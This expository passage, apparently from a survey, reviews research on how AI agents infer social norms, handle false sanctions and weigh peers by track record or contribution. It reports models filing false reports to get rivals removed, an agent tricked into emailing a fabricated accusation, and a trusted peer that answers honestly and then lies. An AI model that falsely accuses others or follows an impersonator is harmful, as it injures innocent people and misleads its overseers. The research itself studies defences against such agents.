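The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a simulated café with five to nine other agents, running errands such as ordering at the counter and leaving. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that all the agents can see for one step. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer always has violations to observe. At each step, the model outputs its guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

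The researchers then hold the model's last stated belief constant and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in a layout the model has not seen, such as a library. Over 50 norms, this gives 150 episodes of each kind. The most direct route always breaks the norm, so a model cannot comply by luck. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes both errands without breaking the norm.

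| Newcomer | Success, familiar layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The errands were easy for the best model, which completed 95.7% of them in the familiar café. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. The human figure shows that people can solve these tasks, but it is weak evidence of how well a typical person would do, because fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and the researchers reported only the best.

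To see what the models learned from, Li and colleagues had another model score every stated belief against the true norm. Beliefs improved most after a model's own violations, less after it saw others break the norm, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps but kept breaking norms after that. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

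In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but gave up the belief only when one of its own moves received a red X. Even if the community had punished only one violation in ten, the chance of 173 unpunished violations in a row would have been about one in 80 million.

An agent that learns mainly from its own violations has to break a rule to learn it. This matters little for a rule about doors, but it is a serious weakness when a single violation could injure someone.

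Models also inferred rules that did not exist, as the learner in the apple world did. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the norm or the instructions. Wynn and colleagues found a related problem when a small language model joined two others to answer exam questions. The two established agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol, and otherwise replied "No response." When the established agents also had meaningless habits, such as using a made-up word, newcomers copied the habits along with the norm, even when the researchers penalised them for doing so.

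GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a similar test in NormGym. The researchers took eight norms on which it had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit. It kept its perfect score on six of them. One likely reason is that a red X marks the exact move that broke the norm, while a refusal to answer could be a response to anything in the message. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is loose.

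Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, which belonged to the same families. The best training combined choosing permitted actions with judging whether other agents' moves broke the norm, and it raised the model's success rate from zero to 13.7%. Training on judgement alone raised its accuracy at judging from 53.4% to 79.9% but left its success rate at zero. After every kind of training, its beliefs still barely changed in response to what other agents did. A larger model might benefit more.

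The researchers also trained simpler agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each violation. The best of these succeeded in 12.7% of episodes in the familiar café. They spent more than half their steps waiting, which avoids sanctions but leaves the errands undone.

### Useful norms and harmful ones

A norm that helps a group lasts only if newcomers learn it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan showed this by giving their agents fixed lifespans and replacing each one that died with a newcomer. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because everyone practised it in view of everyone else. The cleaners' duty to clean the river died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. The whole group lost out, because a clean river let more apples grow. Poor learners also hinder other agents,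 as in NormGym, where the weaker models made the other agents' journeys longer.

An agent that can learn norms learns bad ones as well as good ones, because it learns whatever the group enforces. Wynn and colleagues note that enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule. Some groups in the berry field settled on blue, which no agent preferred, after early planting and punishment happened to favour it. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

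In NormGym, seven of the 11 allocation norms depend on an agent's social group, which its shirt colour indicates. Under one of them, agents from different groups may not be in the marked zone at the same time. These norms harm no one in the simulation, but an agent with a perfect score would just as readily learn rules that segregate people in a real waiting room.

An agent that learns a community's rules from behaviour and sanctions learns only what the group enforces, and must still judge those rules by a separate standard. Even when the agent rejects a rule, knowing it helps the agent predict who will be sanctioned and what would happen if it refused to comply.

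### False sanctions

The description can also be wrong, because agents sometimes sanction others for reasons unrelated to a norm. Agents in the berry field also zapped rivals to get at the berries, and the classifier counted every zap as disapproval. Sharing all sanctions helped those agents learn, but it would let one false sanction mislead every learner at once. False accusations can spread in the same way. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher posing as an agent's owner got the agent to email a fabricated accusation against a person to its whole mailing list.

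A learner can guard against this by considering what a sanction reveals about the agent that imposed it. According to *What people learn from punishment*, human observers already do this. They use a punishment to judge how wrong the act was and what motivated the punisher, and their prior beliefs affect which of the two judgements changes.

The same happens in the café calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the customer who gave the rebuke has a grudge against the man in the orange shirt, and that a customer with a grudge would rebuke him 90% of the time under either rule. The probability of a rebuke under rule B then rises from 5% to 47.5%, and the newcomer's belief in rule A rises to 0.65 instead of 0.95. If the newcomer had already been 95% sure of rule B, it would mainly have changed its mind about the customer, with the probability of a grudge rising from 50% to 91%.

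In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied false accusations among language models that competed in three simulated settings: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbots, and fishing a shared lake. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report violations. At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported.

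Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. The researchers made some by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They prompted others with instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to getting competitors removed through false reports.

The bad actors broke the norms more often than the good agents, and many also misused the reports. The models trained on bad advice and code had not been taught to file false reports, but in the marketing and chatbot settings, a much larger share of their reports was false than of the good agents' reports. One explained its report by writing that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Because of the false reports, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same models filed mostly accurate reports, probably because removing agents that overfish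 leaves more fish for the rest.

Ye and Steinhardt compared this system with four alternatives:

- Checking: a small language model compares the accused agent's recent actions with the norms, and the platform removes the agent only if the check finds a clear violation.
- Checking with retaliation: the platform also removes any agent whose report fails the check.
- Reputation: each agent has a reputation that rises with accurate reports and falls with false ones. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the check takes place only when that score reaches two-thirds.
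- Escalating reputation: this works in the same way, but each further false report does more damage than the one before.

An agent's reputation in the third system is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

where *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check and *f* the number that failed. It starts at 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. The weakness is that an agent can buy false reports with accurate ones. If it files two accurate reports for every false one, its reputation stays at 2/3 for ever.

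In the escalating version, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. One false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3 after ten false reports, an agent would need 330 accurate ones, compared with 20 in the simpler version.

The table shows how well each system told bad agents from good ones. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

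| System | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, instructed | Chatbots, instructed | Fishing, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checking | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Checking with retaliation | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
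| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

"Trained" bad actors learned from bad advice and insecure code, while "instructed" ones were explicitly told to misuse the reports. No system was best in every case. Retaliation worked very well against instructed agents because they filed so many false reports that they were removed. Retaliation did worse than chance against trained agents in the chatbot setting because it also removed honest agents for occasional mistakes.

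Escalating reputation was the most dependable option. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 tested combinations of setting and type of bad actor, and its lowest score was 1.77. It removed half as many good agents as the original system when both removed the same share of bad agents. It is the best choice for a designer who does not know what kind of bad actor to expect.

The simulations were limited to agents that were either good or bad, and the researchers did not test whether a clever adversary could fool the model that checks reports. The check also requires written norms, which a newcomer trying to infer an unwritten rule doesn't have. The newcomer could instead compare one agent's sanctions with everyone else's, but a group that coordinated its false sanctions would pass this check. Reputation also measures only the accuracy of reports, so an agent that truthfully reported every junior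 who broke the 9/1 custom would have an excellent reputation.

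## Choosing which agents to learn from

A learner often cannot judge an answer or a behaviour directly, because it knows too little or the consequences come too late. It can instead judge the source, using a cue such as how successful the source is, whether it has the same goals as the learner, or how often it has been right.

### Success

Copying the most successful agent can fail even when luck played no part in its success, because that success may come at other agents' expense, as in a shared fishery.

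Suppose ten agents fish a lake that can hold at most 800 tonnes of fish. Each season, every agent catches a share of the stock that depends on its effort, and the remaining fish then breed. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use a standard formula for this. If *S* tonnes remain after fishing, the stock grows by

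*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

where *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Let *r* be 0.5 and the stock 500 tonnes. If each agent catches 2% of the stock, it lands 10 tonnes, and 400 tonnes remain. These add 100 tonnes by breeding, so the stock returns to 500 and the agents can carry on indefinitely.

Now one agent doubles its effort and catches 4% of the stock, landing 20 tonnes while the others land 10. The next season's stock is about 490 tonnes, so everyone's catch falls by 2%, but the agent that overfishes still lands twice as much as any other agent.

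In one version of the model, agents decide whether to copy each other by comparing payoffs. When agent *i* meets agent *k*, it adopts *k*'s strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*δ*(*P*ₖ − *P*ᵢ)))

where *P*ₖ and *P*ᵢ are their payoffs and *δ* sets how much the difference counts. If *δ* is 0.2, an agent that landed 10 tonnes copies one that landed 20 with a probability of 88%. The copying goes the other way with a probability of only 12%, so overfishing spreads.

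Once all ten agents catch 4%, they remove 40% of the stock each season. The remaining fish can increase by at most half, so the stock shrinks by at least 10% a season. But the agents still catch more than their original 10 tonnes for four seasons (20, 15.8, 12.8 and 10.6), and the catch drops to 8.9 in the fifth. A critical learner, which abandons copied behaviour when the results are unsatisfactory, would not detect a problem until then. Comparing itself with its neighbours would not help either, because a shrinking stock reduces everyone's catch in the same proportion.

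Gupta and colleagues also ran the fishery with language models, without giving them the payoff formulas. The models read how some of their peers had fared, decided how hard to fish and whether to punish anyone, and voted on a group norm. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds. The researchers then removed social learning, voting or both in runs with three models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

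Societies with neither social learning nor voting survived for 16.2 rounds on average. Social learning alone raised this only to 17.6, and voting alone to 27.1. Voting alone worked especially well when the agents started out selfish, averaging 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents who could see each other's results imitated short-term winners. Social learning alone did better in some societies that started out altruistic, perhaps because the successful agents there were also fishing moderately.

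Success can also make a good example more persuasive. In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed seven GPT-4o agents in a simulated tribe for 30 days. Food was scarce, and agents could share it, form alliances, exploit resources or rob one another. A role model called Elder Yuri always cooperated. At the end of each day, the agents reflected on Yuri's behaviour and updated how much they valued each kind of action. The researchers combined these values into a score from −4 (completely selfish) to 4 (completely cooperative).

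| Version | Selfish agents, days 1–5 | Selfish agents, days 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri succeeds | −0.16 | 0.88 |
| Yuri's cooperation always fails | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| Yuri succeeds, but agents learn that they cannot match him | −0.71 | −0.21 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that followers imitate the success that seems to come from cooperation, rather than cooperation itself. This fits the results for agents that started out selfish, but the agents that started out cooperative became more so even when Yuri failed, moving from −0.62 to 0.73.

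Yuri's success was also poor evidence that cooperation benefits an agent. He began with 396 health points and his followers with 24, so he could survive generosity that might have ruined them. In another version, the researchers made Yuri selfish on day 15, and he began to exploit and rob others. Every follower's score dropped sharply. The initially cooperative agents then recovered, but the initially selfish ones became steadily more selfish. The researchers ran each version only three times.

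A designer who still wants agents to learn from successful agents can measure success by, for example, how much each agent adds to its group's score. This measure would count the harm an overfishing agent does to the others.

### Similar goals

An agent that succeeds honestly can still be a bad one to copy if its goals differ from the learner's. For example, a tourist who hates spicy food gains little by copying the happiest diner in the restaurant, because that diner may like spicy food.

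Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested whether people take this into account. A reward function states how much each outcome is worth to an agent. In the experiment, 150 adults in the United Kingdom moved an avatar around a grid to collect coloured gems, and the researchers gave each participant one of two reward functions. Participants first watched two simulated agents, one with the same reward function as theirs and one with the other. They then faced three kinds of choice:

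- **Hidden gems.** Participants knew what the gems were worth but not where they were, and could see only which way each agent went. Of 72 participants, 63 followed the agent that shared their reward function.
- **New gems.** Participants did not know what any of the gems were worth. In two rounds, 50 and then 55 of the 72 followed the agent that had shared their reward function before.
- **New agents.** Another 78 participants watched two new agents choose among gems alongside the original two. They then had to decide which newcomer to follow. In the first round, 52 followed the one that had chosen like the agent who shared their reward function. In the second, only 41 did, which is close to chance.

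The first two results are clear, but the third is weak evidence that people extend such judgements to strangers. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they had not tried. Only 16 of the 78 mentioned the intended strategy when they explained their choices.

Taylor-Davies and Lucas turned the idea into a rule for artificial learners. The learner chooses each agent with a probability proportional to exp(*w*/*β*), where *w* measures how similar the agent's preferences are to its own and *β* sets how random the choice is. To calculate *w*, they use cosine similarity:

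*w* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* lists the values the learner places on each outcome, and *v* lists the other agent's values. The numerator multiplies the two values for each outcome and sums the results, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of the numbers. In simulations, the learner earned more when it copied agents with similar preferences, and when those agents pursued their preferences consistently.

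The measure can still score the wrong agent higher. Suppose the learner values a red gem at 4 and a blue one at 3. Agent A values them at 3 and 4, and agent B at 5 and 0. The similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 for A and 20/25 = 0.80 for B, so with *β* at 0.1 the learner chooses A about five times as often as B. But if both gems are equally close, A takes the blue one, while B takes the red one that the learner prefers. When the options are few and known, the learner would do better to predict each agent's choice and judge it by the learner's values.

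Estimating everyone's preferences separately also takes a lot of memory. A learner can save some by remembering only which group each agent belongs to and what each group typically wants. With eight groups, the label takes three bits per agent. Taylor-Davies and Lucas found that this works best when the groups differ greatly and the members of each group are alike. People seem to use group labels selectively. *A rational framework for group-based selective social learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) reports three experiments in which people paid attention to what group identity meant in context. A learner that doesn't do this could become biased towards peers of a given identity.

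Learning from agents with similar goals would not solve the problem in the fishery, where every agent wants more fish and the one that overfishes gets the most. It also cannot correct a learner whose own goals are bad, since an agent that wanted to cheat customers would learn from other cheats. Even an agent with the right goals may not know the answer to a question.

### Track record

For questions of fact, a source's past accuracy is usually the most direct cue. Suppose a learner must answer a yes/no question, and one peer has been right in 4 of 5 similar cases. Taking 4/5 as its reliability would be too generous, because with only five cases, a peer that guessed at random would get at least four right about 19% of the time.

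A standard correction is the formula that Brennan and colleagues' counting agent used, (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), applied here to a peer that has been right in *k* of *n* cases. It assumes a uniform prior, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any evidence. A peer that has been right in 4 of 5 cases gets 5/7, or about 71%. One that has been right in 40 of 50 gets about 79%, because the larger sample justifies more confidence in the record. A peer that has been right in all 5 of 5 cases gets 6/7, or about 86%, rather than 100%.

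The learner can then convert each peer's reliability *p* into a weight, the log-odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

It adds the weights of the peers who answer yes and subtracts those of the peers who answer no. This is correct if yes and no are equally likely to begin with, each peer is as reliable when the true answer is yes as when it is no, and the peers make their mistakes independently.

The peer at 5/7 has a weight of ln(2.5) = 0.92. A peer at 55% has a weight of 0.20, so three together have 0.60. If the first peer says yes and the other three say no, the learner should answer yes despite the majority. But the difference is only 0.31, so the probability of yes is about 58%. Five peers at 55% would have outweighed the first. The learner can weigh its own opinion the same way. If it was already 75% sure of no before asking, its own weight of 1.10 would outweigh the first peer's, and it should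 answer no.

A source that is usually wrong is also useful on a yes/no question. A peer that has been right in 1 of 5 cases has a weight of −0.92, so its "yes" is evidence that the answer is no. Such a source is much less useful on a question with ten options, because a wrong answer rules out only one of them.

### When peers share their errors

The sum is valid only if the peers' mistakes are independent. If the three peers at 55% are copies of the same model and always give the same answer, the second and third add no information, so the three together should have a weight of 0.20 rather than 0.60. If there were ten copies, a learner that treated them as independent would give them a combined weight of 2.0. It would side with them against the first peer and be 75% sure of no, even though the evidence makes yes about 67% likely.

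Even partial dependence between peers reduces how much their agreement should count. Suppose the three peers rely on the same web page half the time, and so all give the same answer, but otherwise work independently. Each is still right 55% of the time. The probability that all three say "no" is then 35.8% if "no" is correct and 27.1% if it is wrong. The natural log of the ratio between these probabilities gives a combined weight of 0.28, less than half the simple sum of the three peers' weights.

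A learner cannot detect this problem from individual track records, because each peer's accuracy is the same as before. It also has to record which peers tend to be wrong together. *Σ-Mem* (2026) describes a memory for language models that does something similar. The memory combines estimates of each peer's competence with evidence about the relationships between peers, and updates both from feedback on which answers were correct.

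The record must also credit the right agent. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) reports that GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems in Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, and that 88 were valid after a program checked the plans and GPT-4 revised them. A learner that saw only the final plans would judge GPT-4 to be more than twice as reliable as it is unaided, so it should record each agent's contribution before anything else checks or changes it.

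An agent with few observations of a peer can ask other agents about it, but they may lie, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations of false reports. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) handles this by starting with an estimate based on the agent's own experience of the peer. Other agents' testimony can adjust that estimate but cannot outweigh the agent's own experience.

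### Training a model to use a track record

Language models can assess a track record in words instead of numbers. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, January 2026) describes a way to make them do so. In the main tests, a model sees five earlier questions, each with the answers of four peers, and then a new question with the same peers' answers. Nobody tells the model which earlier answers were correct, so it has to judge them itself. The history can help even when the new question is too hard for the model, if the model knows enough about the earlier questions to see which peer did well.

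A model that sees everything at once tends to concentrate on the new answers and neglect the history. Epistemic Context Learning prevents this by splitting the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a profile of the peers. In one version, it must name the most trustworthy one.
2. The model sees its profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer the history. It then gives its own answer.

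The researchers trained the smaller models by reinforcement learning. In the first stage, a model earned a reward of 1 for naming the reliable peer and 0 for naming any other. In the second, it earned a reward for a correct answer.

The extra reward for naming the reliable peer worked only when training was split into two stages. An early experiment used maths problems, with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong. A small model trained in a single stage reached 73.0% accuracy. Adding the reward lowered this to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess from the new answers which peer was reliable. With two stages and the reward, it reached 81.1%.

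The main tests used 90 questions from MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions) and 40 from GPQA (graduate-level science). In the adversarial setting, one peer was always right and the other three were always wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro when the peers showed their answers but not their reasoning. The researchers trained the two Qwen models and used the others without further training.

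| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | Two stages | Two stages, trusted peer now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 84.4 | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 84.4 | 97.8 | 66.7 |

All five models improved with the two stages. Qwen 3-4B also overtook the much larger Qwen 3-30B, which scored 75.6% without the history. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 90.0% without the history to 100%. But each of the 40 GPQA questions is worth 2.5 percentage points, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

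The method depends on the model recognising the reliable peer. On MMLU-Pro, most models did so more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, the two small Qwen models did so only 40% to 53% of the time, while guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Qwen 3-8B gained nothing overall from its peers on GPQA, scoring 50.0% with the two stages and 52.5% alone.

The benefit was smaller and less consistent in a more natural setting, where four different models all tried to answer correctly. When the strongest of these peers, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the learner, the two stages lowered its GPQA score from 92.5% to 85.0%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it had little to learn from a peer with the same knowledge, which would be another case of shared errors. A free-form profile sometimes led to better answers than naming a single peer.

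### When a trusted source turns bad

A model can score well without using the history if it is good at judging the new answers, so Zhou and colleagues devised two tests to check whether a model uses it. In the first, the peer with the good record gets the new question wrong and one with a bad record gets it right. A model that ignores the history should do about as well as before, while a model that relies on it must do worse. In the second test, all the peers are wrong, so a model can succeed only through its own reasoning.

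The researchers first tried both tests on small models trained in a single stage. When the peers showed their reasoning, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% after the swap, so it had hardly used the history. Its accuracy fell to 48.7% when all the peers were wrong, so it still depended heavily on them. When the peers showed only their answers, the same kind of model fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, although it got 64.9% right when trained to answer alone.

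With Epistemic Context Learning, the swap did much more damage (last column of the table above). Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 66.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 85.6% alone, and from 97.5% to 35.0% on GPQA. These losses are good evidence that the method makes models rely on a track record, but they also mean that a trusted source that turns bad remains a danger. An attacker could answer honestly until the learner trusts it, then lie when it matters.

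GPT-5-mini lost less accuracy than Gemini 3 Flash, probably because it checked the trusted peer's answer more carefully. Zhou and colleagues tried to encourage such checking by having models work out their own answer before combining it with their peers' answers. When all the peers were wrong on GPQA, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35.0% to 55.0%. That is still far below the 90.0% it scored alone, and below the 72.5% it scored when it saw the same wrong answers from peers without any history.

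A learner that relies on a numerical track record is slow to notice when a peer becomes unreliable, just as the counting agent was slow to unlearn. After 50 correct answers out of 50, a peer must make 50 mistakes before its estimated reliability falls to one half. If the learner counts only the last ten cases, five mistakes are enough. But the learner then has less reason to trust a consistently reliable peer, because a perfect record gives an estimated reliability of only 11/12 instead of 51/52.

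A learner that knows a peer may have changed can allow for this directly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gives an example with a partner that is either good at a certain type of job, succeeding 90% of the time, or weak at it, succeeding 30% of the time. The learner starts 70% sure that the partner is good, and one success raises this to 87.5%.

A software change then has a 40% chance of replacing the partner's ability with a fresh draw, in which good and weak are equally likely. The learner should now believe that the partner is good with probability

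0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725

The partner therefore has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the next job of this type. Evidence from before the change still counts, but less. The partner's results on another type of job would not count in this example, because its abilities at the two types are independent.

### Acting on an estimate

Even with a correct estimate, the learner's best choice also depends on the size of the possible losses. In the same example, a failed job would lose 12 points, and using a backup that always succeeds would lose 3.5. Using the partner would lose 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 points on average, so the learner should use it. If a failure lost 20 points instead, the expected loss would be 5.3, so the learner should use the backup.

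*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reports that a memory of past experience with peers changed which peers agents consulted but did not detectably improve the agents' accuracy. The peers differed mainly in what evidence they had access to.

In October 2026, Chu and Huang published a benchmark that tests whether language models act sensibly on what they know about a partner. It has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it improve. The scenarios include all the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice for each decision. A real learner would have to estimate many of these numbers, so the benchmark tests decision-making more than the ability to judge partners from messy evidence.

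GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of them, and Qwen3.8 27B had the lowest rate.

Needless testing was a frequent mistake. In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two contributors before starting work, and in 32 of these it was best not to. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The seven models bought 108 needless tests in total, and 61 of them would have had no expected benefit even if they had been free. A test is worthless if the learner would make equally good decisions without it, even if it reveals something about a contributor. In another scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average.

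Some models also skipped tests that were worth running. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios where testing was the best choice, so simply telling models to check less would not solve the problem.

A learner can also gather evidence through the way it assigns ordinary work. In one scenario, two advisers each propose a shipping route. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later decisions and lowers the total expected cost from 9.28 to 8.68. There were 15 scenarios like this, in which the first choice with the lowest immediate cost was not the best overall. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in all of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. When seven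 matching scenarios offered the same kind of evidence as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought it every time, so a general reluctance to pay for evidence does not explain its results.

Models may also react to evidence in the right direction but too strongly. In 36 pairs of cases, Chu and Huang varied either a partner's record or the rules behind it. Sonnet correctly changed or kept its decision in all 36 pairs, but both of its decisions were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was a performance-based contract after a failed job and the ordinary contract after a success. Sonnet chose a more expensive guarantee after the failure and the performance-based contract after the success.

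Chu and Huang then gave the models the exact probabilities that their partners were in a good or bad state, for 24 of the scenarios. With these probabilities, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed six mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna fixed four but made three new ones.

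## Selecting demonstrations by their effect on the group

Each agent's contribution to its group's result is hard to measure because often only the group's result is recorded. A city may know how many collisions happened at a junction in an hour, but not which drivers made them more likely. A program that learns to drive from recordings of the junction still has to decide whose driving to copy. Copying everyone would include the reckless drivers, and copying only the drivers from hours without collisions would still include any reckless driver who happened to be among careful ones.

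The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives the usual definition of imitation learning, which is learning from the behaviour of proficient agents. This definition assumes that someone has already identified those agents. In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024) developed a way to identify them when only group results are known, building on an idea from the workshop paper *Who to imitate*. Each recording has a desirability score, which rates the outcome of the whole group's behaviour. The method estimates how each demonstrator affects that score, then copies only the demonstrators whose effect is good enough.

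### From group scores to individual ones

The Shapley value is a standard method in economics for dividing a group's score among its members. It measures how much the score changes when a member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose cook X alone makes 2 soups an hour, cook Y alone makes 4, and together they make 10. If X starts, X adds 2 and Y adds 8. If Y starts, Y adds 4 and X adds 6. Each cook's Shapley value is the average of what that cook adds in the two orders, which is 4 for X and 6 for Y. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses the Shapley value to credit single remarks in a conversation. It lists the method's attractive properties, including that the shares add up to the whole gain, members who contribute identically get equal shares, and a member who changes nothing gets nothing.

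The calculation needs scores for groups of every size, including one, and many activities cannot supply them. A game for two players has no score for one player or for three. The Exchange Value gets around this by swapping members instead of adding them. It is the expected change in a group's desirability score when a given agent replaces a randomly chosen member:

EVᵢ = average of [*v*(*S* with *i* in place of *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

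Here *v* is the desirability score, *S* is a group that does not include agent *i*, and *j* is a member of *S*. The average covers every such group and every member *j* that *i* could replace. If several group sizes are possible, each size has equal weight.

For example, four demonstrators, A, B, C and D, are recorded in every possible pair, and the scores are AB 5, AC 4, AD 1, BC 3, BD 0 and CD −1. Replacing B with A in the pair BC raises the score from 3 to 4, and replacing C with A raises it from 3 to 5. Six such swaps are possible for A, and they raise the score by 8/3 on average. When every possible group is recorded and all groups are the same size, subtracting the average score of the groups without the agent from the average score of the groups with it gives the same answer.

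| Demonstrator | Average with | Average without | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/3 | 2/3 | 8/3 |
| B | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 4 | −4 |

These scores happen to fit a pattern in which A always contributes 3 points, B 2, C 1 and D −2. C contributes a point, but its Exchange Value is 0 because its contribution is the average for the four. Exchange Values are always relative to the group, so adding 10 to every score would not change them, and a learner choosing among four terrible drivers would still find that some had positive values. The designer has to check separately that the best demonstrators are good enough to copy.

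### Copying above a threshold

The learner then copies by behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. *Select to Perfect* changes the usual training loss by adding a switch:

*L*(*θ*) = −Σ ln *π*(*a* | *s*) × **1**(EVₙ > *c*)

The sum covers every recorded action *a* by a demonstrator *n* in a situation *s*. The network, with parameters *θ*, gives that action the probability *π*(*a* | *s*), and training increases this probability to reduce the loss. The switch **1**(EVₙ > *c*) equals 1 if the demonstrator's Exchange Value is above the threshold *c* and 0 otherwise, so the network learns nothing from demonstrators at or below the threshold.

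With a threshold of zero, the learner in the example copies A and B. A simpler filter would keep whole recordings that scored well. Keeping every pair that scored at least 1 would drop BD and CD but keep AD, so the learner would copy D as well as A. Raising the minimum score to 4 would exclude D but keep only AB and AC, leaving the learner with two recordings of A's behaviour, one of B's and one of C's. The Exchange Value filter keeps all three recordings of A and all three of B. One of these shows A's behaviour alongside D, which is useful because the learner may also meet partners like D.

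A higher threshold selects better demonstrators but leaves fewer examples to learn from. Franzmeyer and colleagues set it according to how much data they had, copying the top 10%, top third and top half of demonstrators in three domains, respectively.

### Few recordings, or anonymous ones

Real records rarely include every possible group. If the recorded groups are a random sample, the estimates are right on average, but they can be badly wrong for a demonstrator who appears only a few times. Suppose the only recordings in the example are AD, which scored 1, and BC, which scored 3. A and D then both get −2 and B and C both get 2, so the learner would reject its best demonstrator because it was recorded only with a weak partner.

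When data is anonymous and every recording gives its participants new identifiers, each demonstrator seems to appear only once, so everyone in a group gets the same credit.

The remedy in *Select to Perfect* is to cluster demonstrators who seem to contribute similarly and estimate one Exchange Value for each cluster, which pools their recordings. For anonymous data, this takes three steps:

1. Describe each demonstrator by its behaviour, for example by how often it takes each action in common situations.
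2. Use these descriptions to sort the demonstrators into clusters in many different ways.
3. Choose the sorting that makes the Exchange Values vary most across demonstrators.

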